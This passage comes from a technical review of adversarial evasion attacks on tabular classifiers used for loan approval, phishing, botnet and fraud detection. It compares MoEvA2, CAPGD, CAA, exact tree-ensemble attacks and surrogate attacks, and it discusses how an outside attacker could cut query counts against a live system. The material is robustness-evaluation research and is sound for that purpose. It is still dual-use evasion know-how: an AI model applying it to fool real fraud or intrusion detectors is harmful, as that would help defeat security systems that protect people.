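More recent work on other attacks supports the explanation based on flat scores. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked forests and XGBoost models on four cybersecurity datasets, using only queries to the model. They measured robustness as the average accuracy as the allowed change to each feature increased from zero to 0.3 standard deviations.

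One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates a gradient by making a tiny change to one feature at a time and observing the effect on the score. Against XGBoost on phishing data, it left average accuracy at 0.980, compared with 0.981 without an attack. More queries didn't help, because nearly all of its tiny changes fell between the trees' cut-offs. Square Attack, which makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that help, reduced average accuracy to 0.362 with only 150 queries.

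Anyone who tested this model only with ZOO would therefore have concluded that it was almost perfectly robust. MoEvA2 is in between because it makes random changes of varying sizes, but most are small. Larger mutations might well improve its results on tree models.

The experiment also included HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, not its scores. It reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 0.653 on the phishing data, so hiding the scores would have hindered an attacker but not stopped them. Forests weren't always more robust than XGBoost. On the network-traffic dataset UNSW-NB15, Square Attack reduced the forest's average accuracy to 0.184 and XGBoost's to 0.299.

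These three attacks did not enforce domain rules and could change every feature. Square Attack's 150 queries are therefore not directly comparable with the 10,000 children that MoEvA2 generates in a default run, because MoEvA2 needs many of those just to find a record that obeys the rules.

### Valid examples that direct search misses

The most surprising result in the 2024 study is the loan forest's entry in the last column of the table of trees. Direct search left the forest with 22.3% accuracy, but examples made on a neural network, without using the forest, reduced its accuracy to 5.3%.

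The rules and the distance budget don't depend on the model, so a valid adversarial example for a network is also valid for the forest if it fools the forest. So for at least 17% of the bad loans, or about a quarter of those the forest had caught, a valid example existed within the budget but direct search failed to find it.

The 2025 study found the same pattern. Its direct attack left the loan forest at 27.5%, while examples made on VIME and RLN left it at 6.5% and 7.8%, respectively. But examples made on STG left it at 55.4%, so an attacker who had to choose one network in advance might not do as well as the best case.

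The effect is weaker in the other direction. Examples made on the loan forest left the five networks with accuracies between 40.3% and 63.8%. One explanation is that a network's smooth score leads an attack towards broad changes that make a loan look safer, and a forest trained on the same data has learned the same broad patterns. An attack on the forest may instead exploit cut-offs specific to that forest. CAPGD also contributed to the results, because the researchers made the transferred examples with CAA, which includes it.

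Direct search did better in the other seven cases in 2024, though only slightly for XGBoost on loans. But one large failure is enough to show that robust accuracy measured with MoEvA2 can't be assumed to be the worst case. A careful evaluation of a tree model should also include adversarial examples from several neural networks. Evaluators could also add these examples to MoEvA2's starting population, which would give the search a way past the flat regions.

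### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

A tree ensemble has a finite number of cut-offs, so in principle an algorithm can determine for certain whether an adversarial example exists. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to exploit this structure.

Kantchelian and colleagues published the standard exact method in 2016. It turns the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

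- Each cut-off gets a yes-or-no variable, such as "income is below $45,000".
- Constraints keep these variables consistent, so an income below $45,000 must also be below $53,000.
- Each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree, gets a variable that can be active only if every condition on its path holds.
- The values of the active leaves must add up to the wrong class.

A general-purpose solver then finds the record x̃ that solves

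minimise L∞(x − x̃), subject to the ensemble giving x and x̃ different classes.

L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. If the nearest adversarial example is outside the budget, the solver has proved that none exists within the budget. MoEvA2 cannot prove this, because a failed search may have missed an example.

The drawback is that the attack can take hours. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Cascioli and colleagues ran the attack on 10,000 records from each of ten datasets. It took between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours per dataset on XGBoost, and on random forests it reached the six-hour limit for six of the ten datasets.

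Veritas, by Devos and colleagues (2021), doesn't guarantee finding the nearest adversarial example, but on the XGBoost models it was about 12 to 160 times faster than the exact attack. It chooses one leaf from each tree, all with compatible conditions. For instance, it can't combine a leaf that requires an income below $45,000 with one that requires an income above $53,000. A heuristic guides the search towards combinations that move the score furthest within a fixed distance.

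Cascioli and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features, and used this to make both attacks faster. Their method attacks a few hundred records, identifies those features, freezes the rest and removes every branch that this makes unreachable. On average, it left 19% of the features unfrozen and ran 7.7 times faster, with a maximum speedup of about 35 times. It also missed an average of 6.4% of the examples that a full search would find. Repeating the failed cases with the full ensemble recovers them but loses much of the speedup. MoEvA2 could similarly mutate features more often if they were changed in earlier successful attacks.

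Neither attack, as Cascioli and colleagues formulate it, accepts relations between features. The only conditions are the distance and the change of class. Linear relations should fit into the exact method if the program also includes variables for the feature values. The instalment formula isn't linear, but it becomes linear if the attack holds the interest rate and term fixed. Even then, a solver might not finish in reasonable time. The solver-based attack that Ghamizi and colleagues tried in 2020 did accept domain rules, and it had found nothing after 20 hours on a fairly simple credit dataset.

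Exact attacks could still be useful even if they ignore the rules. Any record within an L2 distance of 0.5 changes no feature by more than 0.5. If an exact attack proves that no combination of changes of up to 0.5 per feature fools the forest, then no valid adversarial example exists within that L2 distance either, because the rules can only remove candidates. This would be a good test for the botnet forest, where it is unclear whether the model is robust or the search is weak. The test might be inconclusive, because the exact attack can change every feature by 0.5 at once and so searches a much larger space. The MoEvA2 studies don't report a bound of this kind.

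### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are foundation models for tables, pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. To classify a new record, the model takes it as input along with a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training on the task. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gave them contexts of up to 10,000 records and attacked them with CAA, enforcing the domain rules and a budget of 0.5. The table compares them with the tree models from the same study, whose figures come from MoEvA2 alone because CAPGD can't attack trees.

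| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |

The study concludes that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best older models. That is true compared with STG, which kept an accuracy of 52.6% on loans, but foundation models are about as vulnerable as XGBoost, the more likely alternative in practice. The attack flipped between 56% and 85% of the correct decisions by each of the three models, depending on the dataset.

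MoEvA2's contribution varied by dataset. On phishing addresses, TabICL's accuracy was still 82.9% after CAPGD alone, and MoEvA2 then flipped about three quarters of the remaining records. On loans, CAPGD caused most of the drop in accuracy. The study doesn't report results for MoEvA2 alone on these models.

It also leaves out the botnet and malware data, which have too many features for either model. MoEvA2's clearest failures have been on botnet detection, so the results may make foundation models look easier to attack than they would be across all five datasets.

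*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost, on two other network-traffic datasets. It used a different attack, in which the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate each model's probabilities, ran a gradient attack on the imitation, and tried the resulting examples on the real model. The attack kept each feature within its observed range but did not enforce feature types, immutable features or relations between features.

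The study's most useful addition is a comparison with random noise of the same size. With a budget of 0.5 standard deviations per feature, the attack flipped 64.7% of XGBoost's correct decisions on one dataset, while random noise flipped 26.1%. On the other dataset, TabICL was so fragile that the attack was only 0.6 percentage points better than noise.

The MoEvA2 papers compare the search with other attacks but not with random changes. Random changes would rarely satisfy all 360 botnet rules, so they can't explain much of the success there. They could explain more of the success on loans, where many decisions are close to the threshold and an attack can change income without touching the instalment formula. Testing random changes with the same mutable features, budget and number of queries would show how much of the 97.48% depends on the genetic algorithm.

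## How much computation does the search need?

MoEvA2 is fast enough for someone testing their own model, since it can attack around a thousand records in one to three minutes on a 32-core machine. An outsider attacking a live system would find it much harder to use, because the search requires about 10,000 scores from the model for every record.

### Evaluations per record

The fairest way to compare attacks is to count the candidates the model scores (evaluations), because the count doesn't depend on hardware or code.

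| Attack | Settings | Work per record |
|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | 10 iterations from each of two starting points | About 20 gradient steps |
| MoEvA2 (2024) | 100 generations of 100 children | About 10,000 evaluations |
| CoEvA2 | 10,000 generations of 20 children | About 200,000 evaluations |

A gradient step takes more computation than an evaluation because it also includes a backward pass through the network. But even if each step takes as much computation as four evaluations, MoEvA2 needs over 100 times as much model computation as CAPGD.

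The figure for CoEvA2 counts only new candidates. If the code also rescores the survivors, the total is 400,000.

### Running times

Ghamizi and colleagues took about 24 days to run CoEvA2 on 4,000 requests, using about six cores of the bank's server. That is nearly nine minutes per request, or 52 minutes on a single core. Much of this computation was probably unnecessary, since they suggest that 200 generations can be enough for well-chosen requests. With 200 generations per request, the whole experiment would have taken about half a day.

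For the 2024 study, Simonetto and colleagues timed three attacks on their five networks. The table gives the times in seconds for the fastest and slowest network on each dataset.

| Dataset | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | BF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 1–8 | 70–165 | 27–444 |
| LCLD | 1–5 | 49–124 | 147–754 |
| CTU-13 | 4–9 | 98–157 | 12–924 |
| WiDS | 2–5 | 48–77 | 440–10,472 |

BF*, the graph search, was slower than MoEvA2 in 15 of the 20 cases. Its longest run took almost three hours and lowered TabNet's accuracy on WiDS from 79.7% to 73.1%. MoEvA2 lowered it to 13.9% in 77 seconds.

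The experiments ran on 32 cores with 64 GB of memory. The study doesn't state how many records each time covers, but the times are almost certainly totals for a whole test set, because at 10,472 seconds per record, a thousand records would take four months.

The study's other results allow an estimate of the test set sizes. CAPGD flipped 6,732 records across all the networks. If the URL, LCLD and WiDS test sets were the same size, that total and the share flipped on each network imply roughly 1,000 records per set. The accuracies on CTU-13 are consistent with a test set of 407 records.

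On these estimates, MoEvA2 took 0.07 to 0.18 seconds per attacked record on the first three datasets and 0.25 to 0.4 seconds on CTU-13. If all 32 cores were busy, that is 2 to 13 seconds of single-core work per record, several hundred times less than CoEvA2. The smaller number of evaluations explains a factor of 20 to 40. The rest presumably comes from differences in code, hardware and models, since CoEvA2 scored its candidates with a forest of 500 trees.

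The 2022 paper gives no running times. Simonetto and colleagues attacked its neural networks on 28 cores and its random forests on 128.

### Where the time goes

The papers don't report separate times for the steps of a generation, but the total times give some idea of how long MoEvA2 spends scoring candidates, sorting them and calculating penalties.

On the loan data, MoEvA2 took 49 seconds against VIME and 124 seconds against TabTransformer. Both runs used the same rules, population and number of generations, so nearly all of the 75-second difference must come from the model. Scoring candidates therefore took about 60% of the TabTransformer run, and probably more, because VIME's 49 seconds also include some scoring.

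The experiment with a larger population, on the same network and dataset, allows a rough estimate of the share of run time spent sorting. With ten times the population, the search took 3.4 times as long, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to the selection step. If each generation still created 100 children, the model evaluated no more candidates than before, while the pool to sort grew about sevenfold. Sorting then took about 40% of the original run if sorting time grew in proportion to the pool, but only about 5% if it grew with the square of the pool, as it can in the worst case.

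The time added by the penalties is harder to isolate. By the estimates above, each record took three to four times as long on CTU-13 as on WiDS. CTU-13 has 360 rules and WiDS has 30, but CTU-13 also has four times as many features, which slows down every step.

A tester who has fixed the threshold and the budget could easily save computation by stopping the search once it finds a valid adversarial example. On the 2022 loan network, MoEvA2 reached a success rate of 84% after 12 generations. If it had stopped at its first success on each record, it would have averaged at most 26 generations instead of 100.

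### What more generations buy

Longer searches greatly raised the success rate in some cases and barely changed it in others. On the 2022 botnet network, the rate rose from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500. On the loan network, it rose only three percentage points between 50 and 200 generations.

The 2024 study varied the length of the MoEvA2 stage in CAA. The table gives robust accuracy for eight of the 20 combinations.

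| Network | Dataset | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | CTU-13 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | CTU-13 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabTransformer | CTU-13 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | CTU-13 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| VIME | URL | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| TabNet | URL | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| RLN | WiDS | 61.7 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 56.7 |
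| STG | LCLD | 53.7 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 generations lowered accuracy by more than ten points in five of the 20 combinations: two on CTU-13 and three on URL (VIME, STG and TabNet). In the other 15, accuracy changed by about five points or less. It rose slightly in three of those because long runs can lose valid examples.

Results for foundation models follow a similar pattern. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested searches of 50, 100 and 200 generations against TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Between 50 and 200 generations, robust accuracy more than halved on URL and also fell on WiDS, but hardly changed on LCLD.

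Extra iterations help gradient attacks much less. Raising CAPGD's iterations from 10 to 100 never lowered robust accuracy under CAA by four points or more. In 2022, raising C-PGD's iterations from 500 to 2,000 increased its success rate on loans from 8.88% to 10.75% and left it at zero on botnet traffic.

The sudden drops on CTU-13 make sense because a record counts as a success only once its score crosses the threshold. A search can therefore make steady progress for a long time without changing the success rate. In a 2022 trial run, for example, the botnet network's score was falling slowly but had not reached the threshold after 100 generations. If many records start with similar scores, they may then cross the threshold within a short period.

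The number of features may explain why progress is slow. CoEvA2 makes one mutation per child on average. At that rate, a run of 10,000 children mutates each of the 28 mutable loan features about 357 times, but each of the 432 mutable botnet features only about 23 times.

### Robustness at a fixed budget

A search can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. On CTU-13, RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0% when the search used 10,000 evaluations per record, but a search with 100,000 evaluations per record found many more adversarial examples.

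A fixed search budget can also make models with very different robustness look alike. After 100 generations, RLN and STG had almost the same robust accuracy on CTU-13, 94.0% and 95.3%. After 1,000 generations, RLN's robust accuracy had fallen to 0%, while STG's was still 95.3%.

Doubling the number of generations until accuracy levels off can also stop the search too early. RLN's accuracy fell by less than two points between 50 and 100 generations, then by about 70 points between 100 and 200. A better check would be to track the lowest score among candidates that satisfy the rules and the distance budget. If that score is still falling when the search ends, the result mostly reflects how long the search ran. If it has been flat for hundreds of generations, as it may have been for STG, running the same search longer is unlikely to help, though a different attack might.

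The default budget matters a lot for *TabularBench*, which used it to compare more than 200 models. Simonetto and colleagues tested the best defended models for up to 1,000 generations, and those remained robust. But they describe all five malware networks as completely robust because none lost more than two points under CAA at the default budget, and they left malware out of the later experiments, including the longer searches.

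I would put less weight on the malware result than on the others. The malware data has about 24,000 mutable features, and at one mutation per child, a run of 10,000 children would leave about two thirds of them unmutated. The search can still work, since MoEvA2 fooled a malware forest in 2022 with the same number of generations, and CAPGD can change every feature at once. But I would test these networks with a search of 1,000 generations before calling them robust.

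### Developers and outsiders

Developers have little reason to stop at 100 generations. If time grows in proportion to the number of generations, a run of 1,000 would take 8 to 28 minutes per network on the 2024 hardware. That is a short wait before deploying a loan-approval model, but the total time would be long for a benchmark with hundreds of models and repeated runs.

An outside attacker has to query someone else's system for each evaluation. The bank's model had handled more than 400,000 overdraft requests in 30 months, or about 13,000 a month. Attacking one request with MoEvA2's default settings would take as many queries as the bank normally receives in three weeks, and CoEvA2 would take 15 months' worth. A fraud team would surely notice the traffic, even if the system returned scores instead of decisions.

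The threat model in the 2022 paper lets the attacker submit only records that satisfy every rule, but MoEvA2 also queries the model on invalid candidates. These assumptions are consistent only because the attacker also has the model and can score those candidates privately. On a live system that rejects invalid records before scoring them, the search would get no score for many of its candidates.

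An attacker could make fewer queries by first calculating distances and penalties, which requires no access to the model, and then submitting only valid candidates within the budget. But the search would then lose the guidance it gets from invalid candidates on the way to valid ones. The MoEvA2 papers don't test this.

Among other attacks, more computation doesn't necessarily bring more success. Silva and colleagues timed several on 1,000 network records and a CatBoost model, another kind of tree ensemble. Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, took 422 seconds and changed 9.4% of predictions. A2PM, which bases its changes on the distribution of the data, took 0.17 seconds and changed 89.2%. These records had only four features and no rules relating them, so the result is weak evidence of how A2PM would do on botnet traffic with 360 rules.

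An outsider's most practical option is probably to attack a surrogate, a model they train to imitate the target, like the small networks in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. The attacker makes the training queries only once. Each record then takes 50 gradient steps on the surrogate and needs no queries to the target until the attacker submits the result. An attacker could also run MoEvA2 on a surrogate, for as many generations as they like.

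An attacker can build some surrogates from similar data without querying the target. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested this by giving the attacker's copy of a foundation model different context records from the target's. On WiDS, records from the same source worked about as well as the target's exact context, and on LCLD a fresh sample worked better.

However, examples made on a surrogate may not fool the target. On loans, examples made on VIME reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did, but examples made on STG reduced it only to 52.1%. On phishing addresses, accuracy was still 62.5% with the best surrogate, compared with about 25% under a direct attack. The difference between surrogates on the loan data is so large that submitting ten examples from each would usually identify the better one.

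## When does the search beat gradient attacks, and when does it lose?

In 2022, Simonetto and colleagues found that MoEvA2 far outperformed their gradient attack, C-PGD. Against their loan network, MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of records and C-PGD on 9.85%. On botnet traffic, the rates were 100% and 0%. By 2024, the same group had a much stronger gradient attack, CAPGD, which did better than MoEvA2 in nine of 20 tests and worse in seven. MoEvA2 still does much better on data whose rules tie many features together, and on models whose gradients are missing or misleading.

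### From C-PGD to CAPGD

C-PGD adapts PGD, one of the image attacks that produced nothing usable on the bank's model. PGD moves a record in small steps, each in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, and pulls the record back whenever it leaves the distance budget. C-PGD subtracts rule violations from the quantity it tries to increase:

L(x) = error(x) − sum of penalty(x, ω) over all constraints ω.

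C-PGD uses the same penalties as MoEvA2's third objective, but combines them with the model's error in one number, so one term can outweigh or cancel another, as in any weighted sum. Suppose raising a feature by one unit increases the error by 0.5 but also adds 1 to the penalty for breaking a rule. The combined slope is −0.5, so C-PGD lowers the feature, although raising it would help to fool the model. The penalties for two rules can also push a shared feature in opposite directions and cancel out.

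Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure on the botnet data to such conflicts, as 360 rules each add a term to the sum. C-PGD got the botnet network to misclassify 17.57% of records but never found a record that obeyed the rules. The researchers also tried running plain PGD, then using a mathematical solver to search near its result for a record that obeyed the rules. The solver found a valid record for every botnet record and for 2.43% of loans, but the networks classified all of these valid records correctly.

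CAPGD keeps C-PGD's objective and makes four changes:

- It starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls, for instance when fewer than three quarters of recent steps increased L(x). C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule.
- It uses momentum, so 75% of each move comes from the new step and 25% from the previous move.
- It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
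- It repairs equalities after every step, for example by recalculating a loan's instalment.

Simonetto and colleagues tested versions of CAPGD that each lacked one component. Without adaptive steps, the attack reduced TabNet's accuracy on WiDS to only 42.3%, compared with 10.2% for the full attack. Removing either starting point weakened the attack on every network, except on the botnet data. The repair step mattered only on the loan data, where TabNet's accuracy was 30.4% without it and 6.3% with it. They did not test a version without momentum.

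CAPGD reportedly lowered accuracy by up to 81 points more than C-PGD did, but part of that gap probably comes from a weak baseline. C-PGD ran for only 10 iterations in that comparison, compared with 1,000 in 2022. With 10 iterations, its published schedule starts with a step of a tenth of the perturbation budget and makes each later step ten times shorter. If the schedule alone sets the step lengths, the steps add up to at most about 11% of the budget.

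*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also ran C-PGD for 10 iterations, but there the attack lowered RLN's accuracy on loans from 68.1% to 1.9%. In the 2024 version, it had no effect on RLN. Both versions give the same step schedule, so something else in the code or settings must have changed. In 2023, C-PGD even beat MoEvA2 on one loan network, VIME, lowering its accuracy to 13.7%, compared with 26.9% for MoEvA2. The large gap in 2022 was therefore not due to a general limit of gradient attacks, even before CAPGD.

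### Twenty comparisons

The table shows robust accuracy after CAPGD, then after MoEvA2, with the default settings and a budget of 0.5. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network | URL | LCLD | CTU-13 | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 10.9 / 18.2 | 27.1 / 10.7 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 59.2 |
| RLN | 12.6 / 23.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 97.8 / 94.0 | 61.8 / 67.7 |
| VIME | 56.3 / 56.5 | 2.6 / 24.1 | 95.1 / 40.8 | 51.4 / 59.4 |
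| STG | 72.6 / 58.2 | 55.5 / 55.4 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 65.1 / 68.8 |
| TabNet | 19.3 / 17.5 | 6.3 / 0.8 | 96.1 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 13.9 |
| Average | 34.3 / 34.8 | 18.3 / 18.4 | 95.9 / 65.1 | 47.3 / 53.8 |

If we count a difference only when the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, CAPGD is stronger in nine cases: all five on WiDS, two on URL and two on LCLD. MoEvA2 is stronger in seven: three on CTU-13, two on URL and two on LCLD. The other four are ties, including two networks on CTU-13 that neither attack affected.

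This count doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that gradient attacks on tabular data are faster but less successful than search attacks. The two attacks are almost equal on average on URL and LCLD, and the gradient attack is better on WiDS, so MoEvA2's overall lead depends on the botnet data.

CAPGD and MoEvA2 also succeed on partly different records. Simonetto and colleagues counted the records that CAPGD, MoEvA2 and the graph search BF* each broke in at least one of five runs. CAPGD alone broke 477 records, and MoEvA2 alone broke 953. The paper's other counts imply that, ignoring BF*, MoEvA2 broke 1,310 records that CAPGD missed, CAPGD broke 480 that MoEvA2 missed, and both broke about 6,250. Going by the accuracies in the table, roughly half of the 1,310 are botnet records.

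Longer runs would favour MoEvA2 in some of these cases, because extra generations can help it a lot, while extra iterations help CAPGD very little.

### Changing every feature or only a few

CAPGD's lead on WiDS makes sense if distance is the main obstacle there, as the earlier results suggest. Close to the original record, a smooth model's score changes by about g · δ, where g is the gradient and δ is the change to the record. Among all changes of length ε, the one directly opposite the gradient lowers the score most, by about ε‖g‖.

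A gradient step spreads the budget over every feature that affects the score. Suppose the L2 budget is ε and 100 features each have a slope of s. Changing all of them together lowers the score by 10εs, but using the whole budget on one of them lowers it by only εs. CAPGD can calculate the combined change in a single step, while MoEvA2 has to assemble it from separate mutations over many generations.

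Rules that link features favour attacks that change few features, because a change can break only the rules that involve the changed feature. Changing every feature puts every rule at risk. MoEvA2 starts from a valid record and adds changes gradually, so it can keep the ones that break no rules.

This explanation is an inference, because the studies of CAPGD and MoEvA2 don't report how many features each attack changed. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), by another group, supports part of it. It tested attacks that had no access to the rules between features and concluded that changing fewer features made the resulting records more likely to be valid, presumably because this disturbs fewer of the links between features.

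### Switching off the botnet rules

The botnet data offers a more direct test, because Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAPGD with only some of the 360 rules in force. The four groups of rules are:

- one equality between two sums, which must both give the total number of packets sent and which involve 90 features;
- one equality of the same form for packets received;
- 34 limits of 1,500 bytes per packet;
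- 324 ordering rules, such as "the minimum cannot exceed the maximum".

The table shows robust accuracy for two of the networks. Where CAPGD alone has no effect, any success of CAA comes from its MoEvA2 stage.

| Rules in force | CAPGD on TabNet | CAPGD on VIME | CAA on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| Equality for packets sent | 96.1 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Equality for packets received | 96.1 | 95.1 | 1.9 |
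| 34 bytes-per-packet limits | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% of the ordering rules | 43.0 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| 25% of the ordering rules | 59.9 | 37.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% of the ordering rules | 84.5 | 93.2 | 8.3 |
| All 324 ordering rules | 95.3 | 95.1 | 19.0 |

When only the bytes-per-packet limits applied, CAPGD fooled VIME on every record. VIME's gradient is therefore a good guide, and the other rules must be stopping the attack. A single equality was enough to stop it, and was a bigger obstacle than half of the ordering rules (about 162 inequalities).

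The number of inequalities matters too. Suppose a change to many features has a 99% chance of satisfying each inequality, independently of the others. It would satisfy a given 32 of them (10%) about 72% of the time, but all 324 only about 4% of the time. Real inequalities share features, so they are not independent, but CAPGD's results get worse in a similar way as the number of inequalities grows. MoEvA2's results also get worse, but much less.

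These results explain why removing any one group from the full set never helped CAPGD. Each equality alone is enough to stop it, and the ordering rules together almost stop it too. Removing one group therefore always leaves at least two of these three obstacles.

A single equality is hard for a gradient attack to satisfy because the penalty's slope is the same whether the gap is large or tiny. In a simplified case, suppose a + b must equal c + d, and a step towards fooling the model leaves the left side 0.3 too high. Following the penalty's gradient lowers a and b and raises c and d. If each feature moves by 0.1, the gap goes from 0.3 to −0.1, then back to 0.3. With steps half that size, it ends up alternating between 0.1 and −0.1. Smaller steps can shrink the gap, but it would reach exactly zero only by chance.

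CAPGD's repair step is meant to solve this problem, but it handles only equalities with a single feature on the left side. This probably explains why CAPGD can satisfy the loan data's instalment formula, which has that form, but not the botnet data's packet sums, which don't. This is an inference, because the researchers did not test a repair step that can fix sums.

An evaluator could rewrite the equality as a = c + d − b, with a single feature on the left, so that CAPGD would recalculate a after every step. Rewriting the sums this way would probably not be enough, because the new value might be negative or break one of the ordering rules, and those rules alone nearly stop CAPGD.

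MoEvA2 can avoid the problem by leaving the features in the sums unchanged, as it can with the loan terms. The two equalities involve at most 180 features in total, so at least 252 of the 432 mutable features are in neither. With an average of one mutation per child, about two thirds of children would have no mutation in either sum.

The botnet results show a weakness of general-purpose gradient attacks, but a specialised one might do much better. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one such attack, FENCE, by Chernikova and Oprea, who also designed the features in this botnet dataset. FENCE groups related features into families. At each step it changes the feature with the largest gradient, then updates the features that depend on it. But someone has to program these dependencies for each domain, and Simonetto and colleagues considered the public code too specific to botnets to reuse elsewhere.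 Their studies don't compare FENCE with MoEvA2.

### Missing and misleading gradients

The 20 comparisons leave out random forests and XGBoost, which many organisations use but CAPGD can't attack. Zeng and colleagues similarly say that TabularBench is not organised around the needs of fraud detection, including tree-based production models.

A gradient attack can still target tree models through a surrogate. But the version in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* leaves out CAPGD's repair step and ignores relations between features, so the study doesn't show how well this approach works under strict rules.

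Some models' gradients are a poor guide for attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that CAPGD left TabICL with an accuracy of 82.9% on phishing addresses. The rules can't be the reason, because CAPGD brought RLN down to 11.5% under the same rules and budget. Adversarial examples made against RLN reduced TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, slightly lower than the 20.2% that remained after running CAA directly on TabICL. CAPGD accounted for nearly all of the successes against RLN, so an attacker would have done far better by following RLN's gradient than by following TabICL's own.

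Networks trained to resist gradient attacks can still be vulnerable to the search. In the 2023 study, Simonetto and colleagues trained three phishing networks on adversarial examples that ignored the domain rules. The networks kept accuracies of 79% to 82% under C-PGD and CAPGD, but MoEvA2 reduced two of them to about 57% and the third to 70%. A gradient attack's low success rate on such a network is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The gap was smaller on loans, where MoEvA2 was ahead of the better gradient attack by at most three points.

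If a system returns only its decisions, CAPGD and MoEvA2 cannot be used because both require more information. Silva and colleagues adapted two attacks for this case, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, to respect the properties of tabular data. This added little to the running time. HopSkipJump found about four times as many adversarial examples as Boundary Attack but made larger changes.

### Adding a solver to a gradient attack

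A gradient attack can also use a solver to make its examples satisfy the validity rules. The 2022 attempt failed because the solver's changes undid the misclassification. Ben-Tov and colleagues made this work in CaFA by leaving the solver less to repair.

CaFA begins with a gradient attack designed for tables. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers, and switches categorical features fully from one category to another. One version then freezes the least useful features one at a time to change as few features as possible. If the result breaks rules, the solver looks for new values for up to half of the features, and a binary search keeps that number small.

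The CaFA paper compares its attack with C-PGD and MoEvA2 on three datasets and two types of neural network. CaFA found valid adversarial examples for the largest share of records on every dataset and was the fastest of the attacks that took the rules into account. Without the rules between features, MoEvA2 came close to CaFA on the ordinary networks and beat it on two of the three TabNet models. CaFA's advantage therefore seems to come largely from the solver it uses to satisfy those rules.

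This is the best independent evidence against MoEvA2, but the conditions differed considerably from those in the 20 comparisons. The datasets had only 10 to 13 features. CaFA also learns its rules from the data, and in these experiments each learned rule compared the values of the same features in two records. Such rules can't express the instalment formula or the packet sums.

Some of the learned rules were also wrong. About 12% of genuine test records in the bank dataset broke at least one. MoEvA2 would have lost one of its main advantages on those records, because its starting point would have counted as invalid.

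*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* left out CaFA because the tool that learns its rules can't handle the number of constraints in the MoEvA2 datasets. But those datasets come with written rules, so a tester could skip the learning and give the rules directly to the solver. In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues also call combining gradients with solvers promising. A test on the botnet data would show whether the approach scales to 360 rules. The solver found records that obey those rules in 2022, which is a good sign.

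### CAA: run the cheap attack first

CAPGD and MoEvA2 succeed on different records, so Simonetto and colleagues combined them in CAA, which runs the slower MoEvA2 only where CAPGD fails.

CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy in 19 of the 20 cases, tying with MoEvA2 on the five botnet networks. The exception was STG on loans, where BF* was 0.6 points better. CAA's largest improvement over CAPGD was 96.1 points, for TabNet on botnet traffic, and its largest over MoEvA2 was 21.7 points, for VIME on loans.

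The typical gain over the better of the two attacks is much smaller. Averaged over the five networks, CAA left an accuracy of 27.6% on URL, 12.9% on LCLD and 45.2% on WiDS. These averages are about 7, 5 and 2 points lower than those for CAPGD alone, the better single attack on all three datasets. CAPGD added nothing on CTU-13.

CAA also saves time. If CAPGD takes time a per record, MoEvA2 takes time b, and CAPGD succeeds on a share s of the records, CAA takes about

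a + (1 − s)b

per record. This is less than b whenever s is greater than a/b. In the 2024 experiments, a/b was between about 1% and 9%, so CAPGD had to succeed on only a small share of records to pay for itself. CAA was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone. On the botnet data, where CAPGD always failed, it took 8% to 16% longer.

The 2023 version of CAA ran C-PGD before the other two attacks. The researchers could drop C-PGD because the 2024 version of CAPGD succeeded on every record that C-PGD did. Adding BF* would take a lot of time and find adversarial examples for only five records that CAPGD and MoEvA2 both miss.

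CAA discards CAPGD's failed attempts and starts MoEvA2 from the original record. Some of those attempts may fool the model and break only one rule, or obey the rules and fall just short of the threshold. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, see promise in memetic computing, a closer combination in which a population search also improves individual candidates with local steps, such as gradient steps. A simple version for tabular data could add CAPGD's best attempts to MoEvA2's starting population. This might help most on loans, where CAPGD's repair step can produce exact instalments that MoEvA2 is unlikely to find by mutation.

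### Choosing an attack

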